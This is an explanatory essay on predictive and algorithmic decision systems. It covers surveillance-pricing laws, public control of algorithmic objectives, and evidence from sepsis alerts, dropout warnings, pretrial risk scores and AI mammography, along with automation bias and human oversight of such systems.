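Suppose an insurer wants to learn how common a disease is among people who share certain publicly known characteristics. It collects health data from 10,000 such people and finds that 30% have the disease. If one person had refused to take part, the result would have changed by less than 0.01 percentage points. The insurer can now raise the price for everyone with those characteristics, including people who refused to share their data. Economists call this a data externality, because one person's choice to share affects others.

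Strong privacy protection leaves the problem in place. Under differential privacy, a company adds random noise so that its results reveal almost nothing about whether any one person took part. Formally, take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one person's records. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

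A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's participation can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. Sharing data is then almost risk-free for each individual, so people may reasonably agree to it, but the insurer still learns the 30% figure. Kasy concludes that individual rights over data are "toothless" for managing what companies do with the patterns they find.

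That goes too far for many consumer systems. The insurer in this example can see everyone's characteristics without asking. A shop that wants to set a price for a particular shopper needs two things: a pattern learned from other customers, and facts about this one. Kasy's argument shows that a shopper can't prevent the shop from learning the pattern. But if the law stops the shop from using the shopper's browsing history, the shop can't apply the pattern to them. (It might still treat people who withhold their data as a group and charge them more, which an individual right does nothing to prevent.)

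### How the public could choose an objective

In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, Kasy proposes two legal steps. The first would require anyone running an automated decision system to disclose its objective. Facebook, for example, would have to state that it maximises clicks on advertisements. The second would introduce some form of shared decision-making, perhaps through a council of randomly selected people who hear evidence, debate the objective and possibly make binding changes to it. Kasy also suggests "liquid democracy", in which people either vote on a question or lend their vote to someone they trust.

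Kasy's precedent is Ireland, where randomly chosen citizens debated marriage equality and abortion. They could only make recommendations, though, and Irish voters made the final decisions in referendums. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates about its fraud model. The council objected, but the city ran its pilot anyway. Kasy's proposal differs from such consultation only if its council has real power.

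The EU already has a modest version of the first step, requiring a developer's technical documentation to state what a high-risk system is "designed to optimise for". Regulators can demand that document, but claimants and borrowers cannot, so publishing that statement would be an easy way to test Kasy's idea.

The case for public control is stronger for many predictive systems than for most products because the person they score is not the customer. Companies also use data and expertise to make breakfast cereal, but people who dislike it can buy another brand. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam couldn't switch to a city with a better model, and a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software. The case is weaker for shops with real competitors, because their customers can go elsewhere.

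Kasy also compares the collection of online writing and personal data with the enclosure of common land in Britain, when landowners took over fields that villagers had shared. The comparison explains why he doesn't regard the companies' control of data as an ordinary purchase. But his complaint that profitable objectives can harm the public would also apply to a factory or supermarket that doesn't use AI. Predictive systems differ mainly because somebody has to write down a measurable objective, which gives the public something specific to debate.

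A system can fail to achieve a well-chosen objective. Amsterdam wanted its model to reduce needless investigations and spread the burden equally across groups. Few people would oppose those aims, but the model failed at both. A citizens' council that had approved them would still have needed the pilot and the bias tests to discover the failure. An agency that investigates the top 10% of scores may have no objective to disclose until someone forces it to choose one.

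A council also has to represent the right people. Claimants, taxpayers and people waiting for a payment all have a stake in a fraud check, and a majority could vote for an objective that is harsh on a small group. Kasy's proposals do not specify who counts as affected or what would protect those who lose the vote.

### Labels and bans on surveillance pricing

Recent American laws on surveillance pricing allow a comparison of the two approaches. New York State regulates the procedure. Its current law, as published by the State Senate, requires a business that uses personal data to set someone's price to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A business that ignores a warning from the attorney general can face a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

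The label doesn't tell shoppers whether the price went up or down, which data the seller used or what anyone else would pay. It also falls short of Kasy's first step because it doesn't disclose the objective. If companies comply, labels could still help show how common surveillance pricing is. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, writes that people think grocery stores, airlines and ride-hailing companies use it widely but that public evidence is limited.

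Other places have gone further and banned at least some personal prices. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026. It is based mainly on National Law Review's survey of state laws and the texts of the New York measures.

| Place | What the law does | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State, current law | Requires a label on prices set with personal data | Insurers, banks, some subscription discounts | In force since November 10, 2025 |
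| Maryland | Stops large food shops and food delivery services from using personal data to charge a specific consumer more for untaxed food | Loyalty schemes, promotions, differences in cost | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Bans individual prices based on personal data for groceries and other necessities | Loyalty schemes, discounts | Signed in July 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services; requires a label from other online sellers | Many discounts, loyalty schemes, differences in cost | Starts July 1, 2027 |
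| New York City | Bans surveillance pricing by most businesses | Loyalty schemes and other disclosed discounts | Not yet law; would start a year after becoming law |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Bans surveillance pricing by most businesses | Insurance, credit, disclosed discounts | Not yet law; would start 180 days after becoming law |

Seattle's mayor signed a similar ban in October 2026. New Jersey has also barred shops for a year from introducing electronic shelf labels while it studies them, as WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs the Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) explains. PhillyVoice's *New Jersey bans 'surveillance pricing' for grocery items* (2026) reports that fines in New Jersey can reach $20,000. Maryland gives a business 45 days to correct a violation before the state can act, and shoppers can't sue.

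New York's two bans are close to becoming law. The state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on June 4, 2026, and Campbell (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. In an opinion piece, Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, the bill's sponsors urge her to sign. Smalley reports that advocates worry Hochul could sign the bill but weaken its language by amending it on her own. The city council passed its own bill by 44 votes to 5 on November 12. On December 4, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed it as awaiting the mayor's signature. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it. According to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), it becomes law without his signature after 30 days unless he vetoes it.

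### What the bans would allow

The details of these laws matter because almost every legislature wants to ban personal prices and keep personal discounts. In the earlier example, a shop lists a product at $12 and sends a $2 coupon to an occasional shopper but not to a regular one. Both shoppers would pay the same amounts if the shop instead listed the product at $10 and charged the regular shopper $2 more. Maryland would probably permit the coupon as a promotion, but the surcharge would be illegal there because the state forbids using personal data to charge a particular person more.

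Maryland's legislators also deleted wording that would have covered higher prices for a "group of consumers". Pricing software often sorts shoppers into segments, so a shop might argue that it had raised the price for a segment and not for any single person. Connecticut's definition covers groups.

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) permits certain discounts from a "reference price", which the business must have openly offered to the public for a substantial and recent period. The $2 coupon would be legal if the shop chose recipients only by their past purchases there, told shoppers it was doing so and gave the coupon to everyone who met the published conditions. It would be illegal if the shop also consulted browsing history or a data broker's profile.

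Even the strictest of these bills restricts only the information a seller may combine to charge two people different prices. The seller may still charge them different prices, and the objective is still profit. Kasy's citizens' council would have had to answer a broader question than the one legislators settled.

WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office would allow a coupon for something a family often buys, but not a discount that appears because a shopper has put an item in the basket and hesitated. The bans also probably don't cover random price tests like Instacart's, if those really used no personal data.

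The state bill would allow penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, plus restitution. The city's maximum is $1,000, but Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) notes that each affected consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation. In the coupon example, personal pricing earned the shop an extra 80 cents from two shoppers, or 40 cents each. If the city fined the shop $1,000 for one in every 2,500 such sales, the fines would cancel the extra earnings.

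Catching one in 2,500 is difficult when shoppers see only their own prices. The city's bill therefore borrows from the procedural approach. It would let shoppers ask which personal data a business considered and how it used them, even for a legal discount, and let officials demand the underlying records. A ban on an objective is hard to enforce without such documentation.

Bans also carry more legal risk than labels. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed a retail association's claim that New York's labeling requirement violated its members' freedom of speech. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that parts of the city's ban may be more vulnerable to challenge, because another federal ruling treated recommendations from rent-setting software as commercial speech.

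### Discounts for poorer buyers

Personalized prices can help people with little money. Suppose a product costs a shop $6, and one shopper would pay up to $12 for it while a poorer one would pay up to $8. With a single price, the shop makes a profit of $6 by charging $12 and selling to one of them, or $4 by charging $8 and selling to both. So it charges $12, and the poorer shopper goes without. If it can charge the first shopper $12 and the poorer one $8, it makes a profit of $8 and both get the product.

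But suppose the richer shopper would pay only $9. The best single price is then $8, which earns the shop $4 from two sales. With personal prices, the shop charges $9 and $8 and earns $5. Nobody new can afford the product, and the richer shopper pays a dollar more. Kasy fears that with enough data, sellers will charge everyone the most they would pay, so that even the poorer shopper gains almost nothing from buying.

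The best-known experiment comes from ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose customers in the study were businesses. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, who published the results in 2023, estimated that personal prices would raise profits by 86% compared with the company's original price. Most of that gain did not depend on personal data. Charging everyone a better-chosen price would have raised profits by 55%, and personalising prices added another 19% to that higher level. The state bill's sponsors cite a figure similar to the 86% as an example of surveillance pricing. Compared with the best single price, personal prices left customers as a whole worse off, although more than 60% of them paid less.

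This is decent evidence that personal prices can benefit most buyers. It doesn't show that the buyers who benefit would be poor, because sellers predict what people will pay, not what they earn. Someone with a low income may accept a high price because they can't travel to another shop. New York's city council cites a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged more when a customer's phone battery was low.

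Business groups nevertheless worry about losing discounts. In *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), the Business Council of New York State agrees that companies shouldn't use personal data to charge someone more than the standard price, but objects to losing the power to charge them less. The Partnership for New York City argued that legal risk would discourage even permitted discounts, especially at small firms. Both groups were responding to earlier drafts. The final state bill has more exemptions, but grocers told WXXI News that its requirement to offer discounts "uniformly" could still lead them to drop loyalty schemes.

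The final bill would let a shop offer lower prices to a broad group whose members identify themselves, such as veterans, older people or teachers. That list is open-ended, so a supermarket could probably give 10% off to anyone who declares that they receive food benefits, but it could not give the same discount to people a model has inferred to be poor. The discount will miss people who don't hear about it or are embarrassed to ask, but those who receive it will know why, and those who don't can find out how to qualify.

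## Whether better predictions have led to better outcomes

Much of the case for wider use comes from simulations like the New York bail study, which estimate what would happen if officials followed a model. But some hospitals, schools and courts have used predictive models for years, so researchers can study what happened to the people involved. The results vary considerably, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it helped anyone.

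### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which built a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

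*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC in this test was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops a condition than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

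In 1,000 such stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag roughly 23 of them, along with about 160 patients who didn't have it. Andrew Wong told MedCity News (2021) that the model often raised alerts but had minimal benefit beyond usual care.

Much of the gap comes from what the model was trained to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that arrived after a clinician had acted, since an alert is of little use by then.

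Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients the new version flagged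 had sepsis, about twice the original's share.

That is a real improvement, and it supports the regulators' view that outsiders should test a model where it will be used. But a hospital would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

### When a weak model helped

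None of these studies measured whether alerts saved lives. A trial of the original model at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, came closer to doing so. Between August and December 2019, the hospital randomly assigned emergency patients to have their alerts shown to staff or hidden. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports the results for 598 patients. Patients whose alerts were shown got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over the next four weeks, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others.

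The model was poor, but it probably helped because of how the hospital used it. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so a second person was prompting the doctor and preparing the drug. Epic's director of nursing similarly credited people and process along with the technology in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

The trial covered one emergency department and ended early because the results looked good, and trials that stop for that reason tend to exaggerate benefits. Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021) claims more than the trial measured, which was days alive and out of hospital, a combination of deaths and length of stay.

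*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) includes nine studies that compared care with and without an AI decision-support system. Hospitals using the systems consistently acted faster or diagnosed more. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those weren't randomised. In the largest of the three, which covered 19 hospitals, remote nurses reviewed the system's scores every hour. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than in hospitals that had not yet adopted the system. However, a review for the US health research agency AHRQ concludes that recent studies do not show that sepsis prediction tools reduce deaths or length of stay in adults.

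So far, there is decent evidence that alerts can speed up treatment and weaker evidence that they save lives. Taj and colleagues think the benefit depends as much on who receives an alert and how they respond as on how well the model ranks patients.

### The score that predicted costs

The care-management algorithm described earlier used patients' health care costs as a proxy for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its scores with patients' health. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

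This study shows which people the score selected, but it did not test whether extra care made anyone healthier. It is still strong evidence that predicting the wrong thing can do serious harm, because even a perfect prediction of costs would have missed sick people who got little treatment. Kasy can cite it in support, as can Wang and colleagues, because the harm came from the choice of what to predict. Mullainathan can cite it too, because researchers could correct the fault.

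### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly estimate of each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. The Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income and race, and labelled about 11% of students high-risk.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the system's predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The system's AUC was 0.80, much better than Epic's first model.

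To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just below and just above the threshold, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Students got the high-risk label if their estimated chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. A student at 75% and one at 76% are much alike, but only the first gets the label. If the label leads schools to help students, graduation should be a little more common just below the threshold than just above it.

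Among the 1,888 students nearest the line, the estimated gain was 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 11.6. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a below-average Wisconsin school and a good one. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would have required roughly four times as many students near the line, so the study can't settle whether the labels helped a lot or not at all.

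It also measures only the effect of the label. A counsellor who looked at the underlying estimates, or knew the students, might have helped both the student at 75% and the one at 76%.

The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. But as Liu and colleagues point out, it did not prescribe what to do for them or keep a systematic record of what schools did. Randomised trials of other warning systems have been disappointing too. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools where, after a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly but suspensions and low grades had not changed, though a year is too short to see an effect on graduation.

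DEWS also underestimated most students' chances of graduating, especially white students'. Among students whose real chance was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these white students before others who were just as likely to graduate.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have done as well without scoring individuals. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Among students at the same school, test scores and other individual facts are little help in predicting who will graduate, so the state could instead direct help to schools and districts with low graduation rates. They assume that the help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin.

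The study supports critics of predicting individuals' futures, as the Fragile Families Challenge does, but for a different reason. Dropping out was fairly predictable in Wisconsin, but schools already knew, or could easily have known, where the problem was, and the predictions did not give them a way to fix it.

### Pretrial scores in Kentucky and Dane County

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. In a 2018 study, the law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges then gradually returned to their old habits. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. She also found that the total number of people released rose only slightly, and that missed court dates and new crimes did not fall.

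Stevenson's study compares Kentucky before and after the change, so other events could explain part of the difference. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The trial used a score called the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for age and eight other facts, mostly past convictions and missed court dates. Staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. It came with a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail.

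The table compares the two groups over the first year of the trial.

| Result | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed promise, no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. The judge did pay some attention to the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and about 75% when the judge had. But the share of mistaken decisions stayed the same. A mistake means requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or not requiring it from someone who wouldn't have.

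Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the county would have made more mistakes by following every recommendation than the judge made, mainly because the tool was harsher. In cases where the judge did not see the score, the tool recommended bail for 195 people whom the judge released on a promise, and recommended release on a promise for only 89 people for whom the judge set bail.

This is a direct but limited challenge to the claim that formulas beat judges. The recommendation depends on a threshold as well as a score, so a more lenient threshold might have done better with the same scores. The New York model also learned from far more data. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the analysis covers a single judge, who may have been better than most.

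The trial also supports Kasy's argument that the public should have a say in the objective. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations were probably too severe unless the community considered a new crime or missed court date very serious. The people of Dane County might not consider these outcomes as serious as the recommendations imply.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 3, 2020, county staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody. At that point, researchers still had up to two years of outcomes to collect.

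### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence of success comes from a trial in which Swedish clinics randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the other group, software rated each scan to determine whether it needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists look for cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read with AI.

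The trial mainly checked whether AI missed dangerous cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This was enough to rule out an increase of 20% or more, as the trial was designed to do. The trial showed better screening with less work, but it did not measure deaths, so the effect on survival is unknown.

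Software like this has an easier task than DEWS had. The tumour is already visible in the scan, whereas a 13-year-old's decision to leave school may depend on things that haven't happened yet. A biopsy can settle a suspicious scan within weeks, and doctors have treatments for what they find. Selective labels are also less of a problem, because women with clear scans stay under observation and many of the cancers that radiologists miss are eventually diagnosed and counted.

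Taj and colleagues describe another successful detection trial, in which software examined heart tracings from 22,641 adults for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Doctors who received the software's results newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care.

Wang and colleagues would mostly accept both results, because their objection is to predicting people's futures. Supporters of wider use can fairly cite both trials, but not as evidence that models should set bail.

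### When a prediction helps

These examples suggest that a prediction is most useful when staff can act on it effectively, when what the system predicts is close to what matters, and when the outcome is known soon, so that the organisation can notice and correct mistakes.

| System | Closeness of target to goal | Action available | Time until outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish screening | Close | Biopsy and treatment | Weeks to two years |
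| Epic's original model at MetroHealth | Poor | Antibiotics | Hours to weeks |
| Care-management score | Poor | Extra care | Months |
| DEWS | Close | Left to schools | Four years or more |
| Dane County score | Fairly close | Cash bail | Months |

The action taken on a prediction may matter most. MetroHealth's patients seem to have benefited from an effective drug despite a poor model, whereas DEWS had a good model but no particular remedy to go with it. In Dane County the outcomes were known fairly soon, but it isn't clear that demanding money makes people return to court. Text-message reminders are cheaper and might work better. Researchers in New York found that they reduced missed court dates by about a fifth, and a court can send them to everybody without predicting who will miss a date.

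Five systems are too few to establish a rule, and some trials fit it less neatly. In 2025 the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills reported a randomised trial in child protection, in which children were less likely to be hospitalised with injuries when staff could see a risk score. Forecasting harm to a child is hard, but staff could investigate and intervene. In an earlier experiment at a technology company, the economist Bo Cowgill found that applicants picked for interview by a model were about 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than those picked by human screeners. Here too the company could act on the prediction and soon learned the result. Amsterdam's welfare pilot also produced results quickly, but they were unwelcome.

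### A trial that could settle the question

The Wisconsin study can't show whether DEWS picked the wrong students or the schools had nothing useful to offer them. A better trial would separate these two explanations. A state would pay for a specific tutoring programme and make three lists of students who might benefit, one from the model, one from teachers and one from a simple rule, such as choosing students with poor attendance at schools where few graduate. It would then use a lottery to choose which students on each list get tutoring.

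If tutoring raises graduation rates by five percentage points among the students the model chooses and by two among those the teachers choose, the model is better at finding students whom tutoring helps. If tutoring doesn't raise graduation rates in any group, the state needs to improve the programme before it improves the model. The comparison with the simple rule matters because critics of individual prediction say a similar rule would work as well as a model.

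Such a trial would be large but feasible. If 70% of students on a list would graduate without help, the trial would need about 1,250 students with tutoring and 1,250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. DEWS labelled about 7,000 students in each year group high-risk, so one state could run a trial of that size. Distinguishing a five-point gain from a two-point gain would take around 7,000 students with tutoring and 7,000 without on each list, which means running the trial for several years.

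Courts can randomise whether judges see a score, as Dane County did, even though they can't randomise who is jailed. In that design, a judge might learn from the cases with scores and apply the lesson to the rest. With more judges, a court could avoid this problem by showing scores to some judges and not others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses simulations based on the county's data to examine how such design choices affect the measured result.

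Lenders have the simplest option, which is to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the approval threshold and see who repays. Some of these borrowers would default, but the lender would learn whether it is rejecting people who would repay.

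## Whether a human reviewer can correct the system

Software that applies one formula to everybody will sometimes get an unusual case badly wrong. In Meehl's example, a table predicts that a man will go to the cinema when he has a broken leg. A person who looks at each case before the decision takes effect might catch such mistakes. Most rules on predictive systems, including the AI Act's oversight article and Canada's directive, therefore rely on a human reviewer. The reviewer is also someone claimants can argue with and the public can hold responsible.

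*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made without human involvement. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the software's advice. The other seven ask for "meaningful" review, which roughly means that reviewers can overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh other information. None of the 41 requires an agency to test before launch whether its reviewers can do these things.

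### Green's argument

Green thinks most human reviewers can't correct the system. Rules against fully automated decisions are the easiest to get around, because an agency can comply by having an employee click "approve". Many of these rules also let people ask for a human to review the decision afterwards, but this only helps people who know about the right and have time to use it.

Giving reviewers real discretion doesn't solve the problem either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but in several places they did so mainly to jail people the tool had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In the studies Green cites, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training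 reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction from scratch. Courts have also given reviewers contradictory instructions. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing, but it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence.

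Green also argues that adding a human reviewer shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. In 2020 Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation, and the police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had decided that officers should use it.

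He proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and its oversight before adopting either. An agency would first have to show that the decision suits an algorithm. If the decision needs little individual judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. In cases between these, humans should decide by default unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. The agency would test reviewers in experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and publish the results. It could not start using the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved its report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on new surveillance technology.

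This would have required Amsterdam to run something like its pilot before deciding, which it did anyway, but many other agencies would have had to run one for the first time. It would also be slow, and an elected council may not be very good at judging an experiment.

The evidence that people correct these systems poorly is strong but not uniform. In Dane County, the judge made fewer mistakes than would have resulted from following every recommendation, so overriding the tool helped on balance. Green's evidence also doesn't show that removing reviewers would help, and he doesn't propose removing them.

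### What experiments show about automation bias

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to problems. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

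Experts also make more mistakes when the system's suggestion is wrong. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

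More recent studies use language models, which give fluent reasons for their advice. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% for their diagnoses, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported experiments in which people solving reasoning puzzles could use an AI assistant. Compared with people working alone, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate these effects.

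These results are compatible with the Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists did better with AI. If the software is right often enough, people who follow it too readily can still do better on average than people without it. But they are a poor safeguard when it fails, and the law requires human reviewers for those cases.

People can also be selective about which advice they follow. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 in which participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to act on a low rating, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. The researchers suggest that the officials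 had become more careful after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm.

In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found that reviewers can also adopt an AI's bias. They asked 528 people to choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. With no advice or neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the advice heavily favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. A reviewer can therefore add bias to fair advice or pass on the bias in unfair advice, and nobody can tell which will happen without testing the reviewer and the software together.

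### The screeners who caught wrong scores

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Allegheny child-protection tool. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, using a score from 1 to 20 as a guide. The technical fault mentioned earlier made some of the scores wrong for a time. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They report that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

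The screeners probably succeeded because they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history. A screener can notice when a family with a long record of earlier reports gets a score that would fit a family with none. The screeners' success is good evidence that people with their own information can catch a fault in the software's calculations, but weaker evidence that they can catch a correctly calculated score that is a bad prediction, because the researchers used the corrected score as their standard.

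Green accepts this finding but notes that more studies point the other way. The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if reviewers help mainly when they know something the software doesn't. The Allegheny screener had spoken to someone who knew the family, whereas a radiologist looks at the same scan as the software.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia gave its aged care assessors a lot of independent information but no power to act on it. An assessor interviews each older person who wants subsidised help at home, then enters the answers and the results of up to 11 standard tests into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists both steps among those the department has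 arranged to automate.

There are eight levels of funding, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, and a mistake that places someone one level too low can cost them between A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

The IAT is a fixed-rule system. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it a "rules-based algorithm", and The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the department objected to the word "AI". The funding algorithm considers what a person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors" that complicate their situation. The regulations spell out the first two steps, but the last uses regression equations that, as an official noted in October 2025, the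 regulations did not specify. Someone with the regulations and a completed assessment therefore could not work out the result by hand.

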